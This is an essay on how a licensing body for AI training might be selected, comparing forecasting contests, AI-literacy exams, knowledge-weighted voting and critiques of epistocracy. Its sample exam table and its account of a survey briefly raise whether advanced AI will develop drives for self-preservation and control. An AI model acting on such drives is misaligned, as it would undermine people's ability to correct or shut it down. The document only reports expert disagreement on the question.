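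*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared every forecaster on ForecastBench with the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given, and none clearly beat it after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The comparison weakens the case for both, because the superforecasters had seen the prices too.

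AI systems have since done better in other contests. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and AI systems, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won it before. Good Judgment had also cited the large margins by which Metaculus's professional forecasters beat AI systems, but in the summer contest that Wilson reported, the margin was too small to be statistically significant.

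If the law gave a seat to whoever forecast best, an AI system might already qualify. It would probably also do very well on the reasoning tasks in the Forecasting Proficiency Test, but a high score would be weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it is for a person. The tasks predict accuracy among people, whereas a machine can avoid the errors they test for without being able to forecast. A calculator, for example, never neglects a denominator, but it cannot forecast anything.

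### A people's own record

Suppose somebody showed that an AI system would judge the developer's request better than any person or group. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, uses this kind of case to ask what is wrong with rule by the competent in general. He defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it. The reason is easy to see for some of them. For instance, voters who had passed an exam might favour their own social groups, but an AI belongs to none, though its developer could still have biased it.

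Donahue thinks that rule by AI would still be wrong, because a people needs an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. The achievement has to be collective, so it would not be enough for individual citizens to live admirable lives. If a machine made all the right decisions, the country might become more just, but its citizens would not have achieved that together. He argues that every form of epistocracy has this fault, including rule by human experts.

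One difficulty is how much a people must decide for itself. A country that let an AI system rule on training runs would still make its own decisions about schools, prisons and wars, and could build a moral record through those. Donahue's defenders could reply that some decisions matter much more than others. How much risk to take with everyone's future is a strong candidate for one that a people should not give away.

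A second difficulty is deciding who can claim a decision as their achievement. In a democracy, a few hundred legislators make most laws. If citizens share the credit for those laws because they chose the legislators and can dismiss them, they could also share the credit for decisions made by a panel of experts, or an AI system, that they had chosen and could dismiss. If sharing the credit requires citizens to do much of the moral thinking themselves, voting every few years may not be enough. The objection is strongest against rulers whom citizens cannot remove, but an epistocracy could let citizens remove its rulers.

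The opportunity could also come with a much higher risk of catastrophe. Suppose that decisions by the AI system would leave a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and decisions by citizens a 3 per cent chance. The extra 2 percentage points would be as bad as two halts for Anna, who counts a catastrophe as 100 halts, and as bad as 0.4 of a halt for Ben, who counts it as 20. Foreigners and children would bear much of this risk without sharing in the decision. A catastrophe could also end the people's chance of achieving anything later, so caring about collective achievement is itself a reason to prefer the safer judge.

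But that calculation assumes that somebody has measured the two risks, and none of the methods for testing judgement can do that. Without those measurements, citizens who keep the decision may be giving up no safety, and Donahue's objection does not have to outweigh a known number of deaths. Citizens could also let an AI system estimate the probability of catastrophe, then decide for themselves how much risk to accept. They would still have a real moral choice, as long as they could check the estimate.

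## Could an exam on AI select better voters?

Citizens who let an AI system or a panel of experts estimate the risk can check the estimate only if they know something about AI. A legislature could ensure that they do by requiring the licensing body's members, or the people who elect them, to pass a competence exam. People without degrees or forecasting records could take the exam, and examiners could mark it the same day.

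For ordinary elections, Brennan suggests using existing exams, including the citizenship test and questions from the American National Election Studies. Kogelmann also quotes him suggesting a score of three or higher on the Advanced Placement exams in economics and political science, which American school students take for university credit. Brennan wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2016) that the median voter would fail a first course in either subject. In *Vivek's Civics*, the economist Bryan Caplan defends the general idea, arguing that a test for voters is no more objectionable than a driving test.

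Low scores on surveys like these may partly reflect a lack of effort. *How Egalitarianism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence* describes research by Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia, who found that people scored substantially higher on political knowledge when they had more time or earned money for correct answers. Citizens would probably also try harder if they had to pass to vote. But some would just memorise the answers, which would make their scores weaker evidence of the wider knowledge Brennan hopes such questions indicate.

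### Where agreement on the answers ends

An AI version of the civics questions would cover basic facts about how the technology works, and an AI version of the Advanced Placement papers would resemble the final exam of a university course in machine learning. Neither would have much to do with whether a developer's safeguards will hold. An examiner who wanted to get closer to that question might write items like the five below. The one about temperature, a setting that controls how varied a chatbot's answers are, is adapted from a test for schoolteachers in *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The others are invented.

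| Question | Answer marked correct | Would experts agree? |
|---|---|---|
| What does a language model learn to predict in its first stage of training? | The next piece of text | Yes |
| Which task suits a high temperature, brainstorming new designs or listing a game's characters? | Brainstorming | Yes |
| If two models have the same perplexity, must they be equally capable? | No, their later training may differ | Yes |
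| What does "instrumental convergence" mean? | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are | On the meaning, but not on whether real systems will behave this way |
| Will sufficiently advanced AI develop drives for self-preservation and control? | Unclear | No |

Experts agree on the answer to the second-to-last question but not the last. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 51 per cent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that such drives will emerge, while the rest disagreed or were neutral. Around half the experts would therefore get the last question wrong, whichever answer the examiner marked as correct.

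Asking for the definition of instrumental convergence would favor people who worry about AI catastrophe, because they are more likely to have come across the term. This is true even though examiners could all mark the answers the same way. Similarly, a question about the meaning of "transubstantiation" has a right answer, but more Catholics than atheists would know it.

The question about perplexity is the most useful of the five because experts agree on the answer and voters who know it are harder to mislead. An exam of such questions could test whether people can spot weak evidence, but not whether they can judge how likely the safeguards are to fail, because examiners don't know that either.

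### What 111 experts said they knew

Severin Field's 2025 survey gives a rough idea of how the choice of questions would change who passes. He emailed it to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. About 10 per cent replied, giving him 111 participants. Academics made up 66 per cent of the sample, people in industry 16 per cent and safety researchers 9 per cent.

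Participants rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table has the percentages who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it:

| Concept | Rough meaning | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33 | 30 |
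| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58 | 63 |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same subgoals | 63 | 70 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77 | 80 |
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods for learning from data | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | A simple way to predict yes-or-no outcomes | 2 | 0 |
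| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43 | 26 |
| Markov random fields | A way to model how many variables depend on one another | 41 | 44 |

In Field's study, 21 per cent of respondents said they knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and about 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. The abstract incorrectly describes the 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.

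The least concerned participants knew the least about the safety concepts, but the safety researchers knew some machine-learning concepts less well than other experts did, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. An examiner could therefore favour either side through the choice of topics, even if every question were fair.

Suppose the exam asked only about scalable oversight, and only the 23 per cent of participants who said they knew it well or fairly well passed. Of those who passed, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41 per cent of those who failed and 35 per cent of the whole sample. This one question would therefore more than halve the share of voters who held this view. A question about Markov random fields would probably raise that share, but by less, since the most concerned participants were only slightly less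 familiar with machine learning.

People can also hold a view without knowing the technical term for it, and they would fail an exam on vocabulary. If 51 per cent expected drives for self-preservation and 63 per cent knew almost nothing about instrumental convergence, at least 14 per cent must have accepted much of the idea without knowing its name.

### Does knowledge lead to concern?

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, a test of safety concepts would select people who had considered the arguments and were more concerned because of what they had learned. But concern could also come before knowledge. Someone who already fears AI catastrophe has a reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary, whereas a researcher who thinks the idea is silly may read no more than one article.

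The survey can't separate these explanations, and the link itself is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Field's percentages and averages also imply that only seven or eight safety researchers answered these questions. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with the term, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if there was no link among the other experts.

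Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant was randomly given one of four readings: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies, a dramatic account of the near future, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge leads to concern, because people can't learn much from a short passage and only 87 participants reached this stage, about 22 for each reading.

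A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk and responded to questions and counterarguments. The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI development went largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

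The newcomers' response fits the idea that hearing the arguments makes people more concerned, though a persuasive speaker or social pressure could also explain some of the change. Concern may also lead people to seek out the arguments, since those who chose to attend already put the risk at about 50 per cent. Familiarity had no significant link with their estimates before the talk, which is evidence against a strong effect in either direction, but only among people worried enough to attend.

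Even if learning the concepts makes people more concerned, it may not make them more accurate. Most of the literature on instrumental convergence comes from people who take the danger seriously, and reading a lot of one side's work can make someone more confident in a mistake. An exam on the best arguments against catastrophe might pass a group that is much less worried. A fair exam would need to cover both sides, and whoever wrote it would have to decide how many questions to give each.

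### What AI literacy tests measure

Field's participants rated their own knowledge, which can be a poor guide to what people know. Zhang and colleagues gave 288 teachers in Taiwan a test of AI literacy (the knowledge and skills people need to use AI sensibly) and asked them to rate themselves. The correlations between ratings and scores were only 0.07 to 0.24. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) found almost no relationship between self-ratings and scores among 514 people in Germany, with a correlation of 0.04.

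Field asked about specific terms instead of general skill, so his participants' ratings may be more reliable. A computer scientist probably knows whether they have heard of Markov random fields. But an expert who claims to know a term well could still fail to explain it, and the exam would reveal that.

Several researchers have written tests that an examiner could borrow. Markus and colleagues collected 282 questions from existing tests and online courses, and kept only those with clear, standard answers. After further checks, 51 multiple-choice questions remained, covering how AI works, how to use, create and recognise it, generative AI, and ethics. Requiring standard answers is a sensible way to make a test reliable, but it excludes the disputed questions that matter most to the licensing body.

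Scores on the test had a correlation of 0.42 with scores on a five-question quiz that required technical knowledge, mostly about computing, so the test measures something beyond familiarity with its own questions. People with a background in computer science also scored higher on the test than others. Neither result is evidence about how well anyone judges the risk of catastrophe.

Another test, GLAT, comes closer to measuring practical skill. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) describes its 20 multiple-choice questions, which cover understanding generative AI, applying it, creating with it and making ethical judgements about it. In *GLAT* (2024), the test's developers report that scores predicted how well learners did on chatbot-assisted tasks, while learners' ratings of their own ChatGPT skill did not. That makes GLAT a better guide than self-assessment for a teacher who wants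 to know which students need help. But someone can be good at getting useful answers from a chatbot without being able to judge whether a more capable system would stay under control.

Zhang and colleagues also criticise some of GLAT's questions as too technical for schoolteachers. A teacher who did not know the word "tokenisation" (splitting text into the pieces that a model processes) might get a question wrong and still use AI well in class. Similarly, a careful voter might get a question wrong because they did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence".

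Some studies compare AI literacy with attitudes to risk, but they don't check whether those attitudes are justified. In *Development and validation of the AI literacy, risk perception, and academic confidence questionnaire* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that Chinese trainee teachers who had used AI scored higher on literacy but slightly lower on risk perception than those who had not. Chiara Longoni, a marketing professor, discussed nearly the opposite pattern on a call for investors and journalists, recorded in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025). Her paper found that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI.

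Nobody has shown that any of these tests predicts sound judgement about AI catastrophe, and this is hard to show without a track record. As a partial check, researchers could give a test to a few hundred people, ask them to forecast smaller AI incidents over the next year, and see whether high scorers forecast better. This would be worth doing before any legislature adopted an exam.

### Who writes the questions

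The U.S. Supreme Court's *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) recounts how seven Southern states, beginning in 1890, adopted tests designed to keep Black citizens from voting. The states typically required voters to be able to read and write. In each state, more than two-thirds of Black adults were illiterate, compared with less than a quarter of white adults, so the requirement would have disproportionately excluded Black citizens even if officials had marked every test fairly.

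Officials didn't mark the literacy tests fairly. The states created other ways for illiterate white people to qualify, such as showing that they "understood" part of the state constitution. Four states let the county registrar decide whether an applicant's interpretation was reasonable (Facing South, 1982). One white applicant in Louisiana satisfied the registrar by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". A registrar in Mississippi made Black applicants interpret a provision about the interest rate on the "Chickasaw School Fund", and another rejected six Black applicants with university degrees. By 1964, only 6.4 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote.

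Registrars could also give people different questions. The National Archives' *Voting Rights in the Early 1960s* (2016) compares two applicants who saw the same registrar in Mississippi. The white applicant had to interpret a short guarantee of due process, wrote one vague sentence and passed. The Black applicant got a harder section on retrospective laws, answered it thoroughly and failed.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended such tests in places where fewer than half of adults were registered or had voted. Congress extended the ban nationwide for five years in 1970, and the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights later listed it as permanent. The Act's definition of a test includes any requirement to show knowledge of a particular subject, so an American state could not require voters to pass an exam on AI. But the ban applies to registering and voting, and would not obviously prevent an exam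 for people seeking a seat on a licensing body.

A modern exam could avoid many of the old abuses. Everyone could answer the same multiple-choice questions, and a computer could mark them without knowing anyone's race. But the choice of subject would still matter, as it did with literacy. In the German study, people with a university degree averaged 31 correct answers out of 51, and people without one averaged 27. A high pass mark would exclude a larger share of people without degrees, even if the questions had clear answers and nobody cheated.

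Ilya Somin, a law professor whom López-Guerra quotes, sees grave dangers in voting tests because incumbent legislators would have to approve them. Incumbents have an interest in who passes. A government that wanted a training run to go ahead could fill the exam with questions about machine learning, and one that wanted to stop it could add more about AI safety. Developers would have a similar interest, and they employ many of the people best able to write the questions. Caplan's comparison with driving tests is weakest here, because a driving examiner doesn't gain or lose power depending on who passes, and anyone can compare driving test results with accident records.

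López-Guerra accepts that Somin is generally right about the danger. Somin had made a similar objection to the enfranchisement lottery, arguing that its organisers could bias the information voters receive. López-Guerra replies that biasing exam questions would be just as feasible. He thinks many measures could protect either scheme from incumbents to a large extent, though never perfectly, and that in some circumstances such protection may not be possible. In his view, the risk does not outweigh the potential benefits in every place.

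That is a reasonable reply for a country with strong independent institutions. An agency outside the government's control could keep a large bank of questions and draw a few at random for each exam. It could also require every question to be approved by both experts who are worried about AI and experts who aren't. That would make it harder to include a loaded question, but it would also remove the disputed questions, leaving an exam much like the one that Markus and colleagues wrote.

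The agency might go further and adjust the mix of questions until worried and unworried people passed at the same rate. If worried people do better on safety questions only because they were already interested in AI, the adjustment would remove a bias. But if learning about AI safety gives people good reasons to worry, it would make the exam worse at selecting for the knowledge it was meant to test. Field's survey can't show which is true. *The Promise and Peril of Epistocracy* (Somin, 2019) suggests that the biggest shortcoming of epistocracy may be that we don't know enough to make it work well. The agency would already face that problem while writing the first exam.

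## Would a group chosen for its knowledge decide better?

Even if the agency wrote a fair exam on things that help people judge the developer's request, the people who passed might judge the request no better than the people who failed. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, say this could happen because of selection bias, a distortion that arises when people who pass a test also differ from those who fail in other ways that affect their judgement.

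They compare knowledge to statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. People usually take statins because their risk is already high, so as a group they may still have more heart disease than people who don't take them. Knowledge could likewise improve the judgement of everyone who has it, even if whatever led them to acquire it makes their judgement worse.

Suppose knowledge adds 10 percentage points to anyone's chance of being right. Without it, people with a certain trait are right 40 per cent of the time and everyone else 60 per cent. The trait is common among people who study the subject, so 80 per cent of those who pass the exam have it, compared with 20 per cent of those who fail. The two groups are then right this often:

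Pass: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54 per cent

Fail: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 56 per cent

The trait puts the people who pass 12 points behind (the 20-point gap in accuracy times the difference of 0.6 in how common the trait is), and their greater knowledge offsets only 10 of those points. If 70 per cent of those who passed and 30 per cent of those who failed had the trait, it would put those who passed only 8 points behind, and their knowledge would make them the more accurate group.

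In the original example, teaching people would help much more than excluding them. With half the population passing the test, voters would be right 55 per cent of the time on average if everyone voted and 54 per cent if only those who passed voted. If the other half learned the material too, the average would rise to 60 per cent.

### The demographic objection

Estlund raised a narrower version of this worry, the demographic objection, against Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes. Educated people might share biases of race or class that do more harm than their education does good. Ingham and Wiens argue that the problem can arise even if nobody who passes the exam is prejudiced or selfish.

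They imagine an election in which Party A is the better choice and Party B has a history of encouraging racial division. Members of the racial majority are more likely to go to university, so they are more likely to pass an exam in economics. Minority voters distrust Party B because of its history and mostly vote for Party A, which happens to be better for unrelated reasons. Minority voters therefore choose the better party more often than the people who passed the exam.

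Motives can have a similar effect. One vote almost never changes an election, so most people have little reason to study the candidates. Those who study them anyway may be partisans who enjoy having their opinions confirmed or want material for arguments. People without strong loyalties might make better use of the same facts, but they have less reason to look for them. An exam on the candidates' policies could therefore select the partisans.

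Brennan's paper *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* answers two versions of the objection. One is that unequal representation is unfair in itself, and the other is that it will harm people who are already disadvantaged. On fairness, he points out in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020) that advantaged people also vote at higher rates in democracies, even where voting is compulsory. He then ranks eight systems, starting with the one that gives advantaged people the least extra power:

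1. Simulated oracle
2. Enfranchisement lottery
3. Democracy with compulsory voting
4. Democracy with voluntary voting
5. Values-only voting
6. Council with a veto
7. Plural voting
8. Votes only for people who qualify

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that democracy represents everyone equally, but it doesn't support the designs that best fit a licensing body for AI. A council with a veto ranks sixth and a competence exam for voters ranks last, both below ordinary elections.

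Brennan replies that the objection about harmful results depends on doubtful empirical assumptions, mainly that people vote for their own interests. Ingham and Wiens think this reply addresses only one possible source of bias. They seem right, since the minority voters in their example would still do better if everyone voted for what they thought was best for the country.

### What the argument leaves open

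Ingham and Wiens conclude that nobody has a reason to expect knowledgeable voters to do better, and that this is enough to rule out restricting the vote as a practical proposal. They do not conclude that knowledgeable voters would do worse. To find out which group does better, someone would have to know which option was right in many past decisions and count who chose it, and reasonable people disagree about which options were right.

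They also say that this does not support universal suffrage. If a board of experts already licensed AI training, the same argument would give no reason to expect better decisions from giving its power to the whole electorate.

"No reason" may be too strong. A legislature that had no idea whether the hidden traits of knowledgeable people helped or harmed their judgement could treat both as equally likely. The possible help and harm would then cancel out, and the legislature would still expect the 10-point gain from knowledge. Ingham and Wiens could answer that not knowing about the traits is no evidence that they balance out, and that partisanship is a specific reason to expect harm. The strength of that answer depends on the subject and on who chooses to study it.

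### Fear among the people who study AI

People may go into AI safety research because they already fear catastrophe, and people who don't fear it may be more willing to stay at AI companies. Whether fear makes someone's judgement worse depends on the system they are judging. Suppose fear is the trait in the earlier example. If the developer's system is safe, fearful people start at 40 per cent and the rest at 60. If approving it would cause a catastrophe, the figures are the other way round. With half the population passing the exam, the average person in each group would be right this often:

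| Who decides | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 55% | 55% |
| Those who pass, if 80% of them are fearful | 54% | 66% |
| Those who pass, if 80% of them are unafraid | 66% | 54% |

A legislature that thought the system equally likely to be safe or dangerous would expect either expert group to be right 60 per cent of the time, so choosing people by knowledge would still help on average. But the two groups make different mistakes. Anna, who gives more weight to a catastrophe than Ben does, would prefer the fearful experts if she put the chance of danger above about 1 per cent, while Ben would prefer them only above about 5 per cent. Each would refuse permission at nearly the same threshold, so they would disagree about which experts to appoint for the same reason they disagree about the request.

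Some evidence links fear of AI catastrophe to choice of career. In Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, participants rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap between safety researchers and the other two groups is too large to put down to chance, even though the survey included only about seven safety researchers. But the survey can't show whether the fear or the career came first.

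Experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament were also much more likely than superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. This fits the idea that many came to AI risk through a movement that already worried about it, though some may have gone to their first meetup after they started working in the field.

The evidence about who stays at AI companies is weaker still. Only about 14 people in industry rated Field's statement, so the gap between them and the academics could easily be due to chance. Many of them may also not have worked on the most advanced systems. Fear can also be a reason to stay if someone thinks, as Dario Amodei might, that a less careful person would take their place.

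No study seems to compare people who leave AI companies with those who stay. Researchers could ask machine-learning students about catastrophe before they choose jobs, then follow them for several years. If the students who later joined safety teams were already the most worried, selection would explain at least part of the gap in Field's survey.

Ingham and Wiens accept that engineers should choose between designs for a bridge. Engineers differ from other people in class and gender, but those differences probably don't affect which design they prefer, and a panel can exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. Some of the licensing body's work is similar, such as checking whether a model's score has crossed an agreed threshold. Auditors should get the same result whether they are fearful or hopeful about AI.

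Experts might well disagree about whether the safeguards will hold in a system nobody has built, because the evidence leaves more room for their existing beliefs than it does for a bridge. Bridge engineers also see whether their bridges stay up, so they would probably have noticed by now if some shared trait led them to choose bad designs. Safety researchers and company engineers have had no such feedback about catastrophe.

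### Correcting the votes with a model

The simulated oracle lets everyone vote, so it can't exclude the wrong people. In the version that Ahlstrom-Vij describes, based on work by Scott Althaus, statisticians use voters' preferences, test scores and personal details (such as age, income, race and party) to fit a logistic regression, an equation for the probability *P* that a person supports an option:

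log(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = constant + *b* × knowledge + a term for each personal detail

They then give everyone a perfect knowledge score in the equation, leave the other details unchanged, and average the new probabilities to decide the vote.

Ahlstrom-Vij tried this on the British Election Study's 2017 survey, as if the people surveyed had been the whole electorate in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Of those who reported voting, 49.4 per cent had chosen Remain. He fitted three models with different personal details:

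| Details held constant | Modelled support for Remain | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 55.7% | +6.3 |
| Also party and union membership | 54.5% | +5.1 |
| Also authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | +2.5 |

Estimates of what a better-informed public would want depend on the details a statistician chooses, although Brennan wrote in the Los Angeles Times that any statistician could calculate them. Remain wins in all three models here, but the results are almost four points apart. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging several reasonable models when people disagree about which to use. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide which models are reasonable.

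Adding authoritarian attitudes (measured by questions on traditional values, the death penalty and prison sentences) to the model halved the effect of knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij would rather leave them out of the main model, because learning about politics may change how people express an authoritarian disposition, and holding it constant would hide that change. But if the disposition comes first, and makes people both less likely to learn about politics and more likely to vote Leave, a model without it would attribute some of its effect to knowledge. The survey alone can't show which explanation is right.

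Ingham and Wiens ask why some people get perfect scores while others with the same recorded details don't. Those who do may be more ambitious, have different personalities or enjoy confirming their prejudices, and any of these could also affect how they vote. The model corrects only for traits that someone has measured. Brennan admits that the correction may be imperfect, but he would publish the raw data so that newspapers and political scientists could check the calculations. They could then find mistakes in the arithmetic, but they couldn't adjust for a trait that nobody had asked about.

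Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if critics can name a missing trait, statisticians should build a better model. Critics who say only that some unknown trait might be missing are demanding certainty, which no electoral system could offer, since voter suppression or low turnout can also distort an ordinary election. This is a good answer to the objection that bias is merely possible, but it is less convincing when adding one known trait halves the estimated change in Remain's share. Another trait with as large an effect would have removed the rest of the change and left Remain at about 49.4 per cent, where it started.

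The same difficulty would arise in a public vote on the developer's request. Suppose half the voters know a lot about AI, and 60 per cent of them want to refuse permission, compared with 40 per cent of the other half. Suppose also that the whole difference comes from fears that people had before they learned about AI. The vote would be a tie, but statisticians who hadn't measured fear would attribute the difference to knowledge and conclude that 60 per cent of an informed public would refuse.

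Researchers could ask voters how afraid they are and hold that constant, which would bring the figure back to 50 per cent. But if learning about AI had caused the fear, this would hide a real effect of knowledge. To separate the two explanations, researchers could teach a random half of a large sample about AI and compare the two halves' votes, although they would first have to agree on a fair course.

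The method also needs many voters. Ahlstrom-Vij would probably not use a model this complex for an electorate of fewer than 1,000 people. The method could therefore replace a referendum on the request or an election for the licensing body, but it could not correct the votes of a nine-member board.

### When the whole panel makes the same mistake

Ingham and Wiens compare the average knowledgeable voter with the average voter, and set aside how votes combine. Even if an exam picked better individuals, they might not make a better group. If nine experts are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be right about 73 per cent of the time. Under the same assumption, a majority of 101 citizens who are each right only 55 per cent of the time will be right about 84 per cent of the time.

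Neither group's mistakes would be independent. The experts would probably have read the same papers and relied on the same evidence from the developer. If all nine always reached the same answer, the panel would be right only as often as one expert, 60 per cent of the time. Citizens who all watched the same news would also tend to make the same mistakes.

The effect of shared errors is easier to see with numerical estimates, such as the chance that a safeguard will fail. Suppose each member's estimate has an expected squared error *s* and the errors of any two members have a correlation *r*. If errors average out to zero in the long run, the mean of *n* estimates has an expected squared error of

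*s* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Adding members shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. Here are two invented panels of nine:

| Panel | One member's error (*s*) | Correlation (*r*) | Panel's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individuals | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Mixed group | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.43 |

The mixed group's members are individually less accurate, but their average is more accurate because their errors partly cancel out. The error of the best individuals' average could never fall below 0.6, however many of them joined. But if the correlation between errors in the mixed group were 0.4, its error would be 0.70, and the group of best individuals would be more accurate. Researchers could estimate these correlations from forecasts of smaller AI incidents, though people whose errors differ on those incidents might still make the same mistake about catastrophe.

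Méndez, a critic of epistocracy, argues that well-informed people would tend to come from similar social backgrounds, so they would share biases and lack information about how other people want policies carried out. For example, the AI researchers on a panel might all underestimate how much a delay in new medicines would matter to patients who can't afford the existing ones.

Better information may not remove the errors that voters share. Sekhon's *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies* matched American voters who were similar at the start of an election campaign, then compared those whose level of political information changed with those whose level did not. The two groups' voting intentions differed in September, but they voted alike on election day. Sekhon suggests that parties, interest groups and opinion polls give inattentive voters enough guidance to vote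 as informed people do. This doesn't mean that either kind of voter votes well, and Sekhon thinks informed and uninformed voters share whatever faults they have.

In Mexico, by contrast, informed and uninformed voters still voted differently on election day, which Sekhon links to the weaker political institutions of new democracies. A vote on AI training might be more like Mexico's, because parties and interest groups have had little time to develop clear positions on whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Knowledge could then affect people's votes more, but so could whatever led them to acquire it.

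A legislature could reduce shared errors by appointing a mix of safety researchers, company engineers, superforecasters and ordinary citizens. This works best when the groups err in opposite directions. But superforecasters and domain experts both thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, so any average of their forecasts would also have been far too low.

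## Why might reasonable citizens reject being ranked by competence?

If a legislature found a group of people who judged AI risk better than everyone else, other citizens could admit this and still ask why it gives the group a right to rule them. David Estlund thinks that knowing better is not enough to justify such a right. Brennan counts this among the best criticisms of epistocracy, and several other philosophers have tried to repair, replace or refute it.

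### From knowing better to ruling

Estlund begins by making the case for epistocracy as strong as he can. As Brennan summarises it in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the case has three steps:

1. At least some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some citizens know more of these answers than others.
3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over people who know less.

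Some defenders of democracy deny that political questions have correct answers. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, thinks this denial has unacceptable implications. He uses "true" in a very modest sense, so that if sex discrimination is unjust, it is true that it is unjust. Anyone who denies even this has to say that civil-rights campaigners were confused when they tried to make the law more just.

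Other defenders of democracy argue that it matters because it is fair, without claiming that it produces correct answers. Estlund replies that tossing a coin between two policies is also fair, since nobody has more influence than anyone else. Few people would accept a government that worked this way, which suggests that people want voting to produce better decisions than chance would. He also accepts that some people know better than others, because nearly everyone thinks some people have much worse political judgement than others.

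Estlund rejects the remaining step, from expertise to authority, by which he means the moral power to give people duties by commanding them. A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so political experts need some other basis for their authority. Estlund asks them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls it the expert/boss fallacy to think that their knowledge is enough.

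Estlund sets out what else they need in his qualified acceptability requirement. Nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over anyone else, he writes, without "a justification that could be accepted by all qualified points of view". This means rulers must be able to justify their power to every reasonable person they rule, using only claims that the person could accept without a religious or philosophical conversion. A true justification may still fail this test. If the pope really did know God's will, Estlund thinks it would still be wrong to force atheists to obey laws that rested on Catholic doctrine.

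### Whose objections count

The requirement does not give everyone a veto. In his 2003 paper, Estlund discounts the objections of someone who rejects a constitution because it does not make him king, or because it gives too much power to the fairies. He also discounts objections from people who think their own race should rule the others, because if those counted, sensible laws would need the approval of Nazis. But a point of view can be wrong and still be qualified, like that of the atheists in the example of the pope. For cases between these, Estlund gives no general rule for telling who is qualified.

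Epistocracy can justify giving some citizens power over others only by publicly ranking them as better judges, which Estlund calls an invidious comparison. He thinks no such ranking will be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, because reasonable people disagree about what political wisdom is and who has it.

The philosopher Yuval Eylon argued that a stable majority rules everyone else in much the same way as an educated elite would. Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, answers that a law giving graduates two votes singles them out before anyone has voted, so everyone else can ask "why them and not me?" A majority is whichever people happen to vote the same way, each with one vote, and nobody has to call them wiser. Majority rule still needs a justification that all qualified people could accept, but that justification does not have to rank them.

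If graduates had extra votes, everyone else could complain that the law treated their judgement as worth less than their neighbours'. Citizens who are outvoted under equal voting have no such complaint. Jay (2009), in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy*, is not convinced, because the people who lose a vote must still obey the people who win it. He is right that majorities rule minorities, but under equal voting the law still gives each citizen's judgement the same weight.

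### Why education is not enough

Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes is the hardest case for Estlund, because Estlund accepts that no reasonable person could deny that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely, other things being equal. But other things may not be equal when only some people are educated. This is the demographic objection, and Estlund's argument only needs it to be reasonable, not correct.

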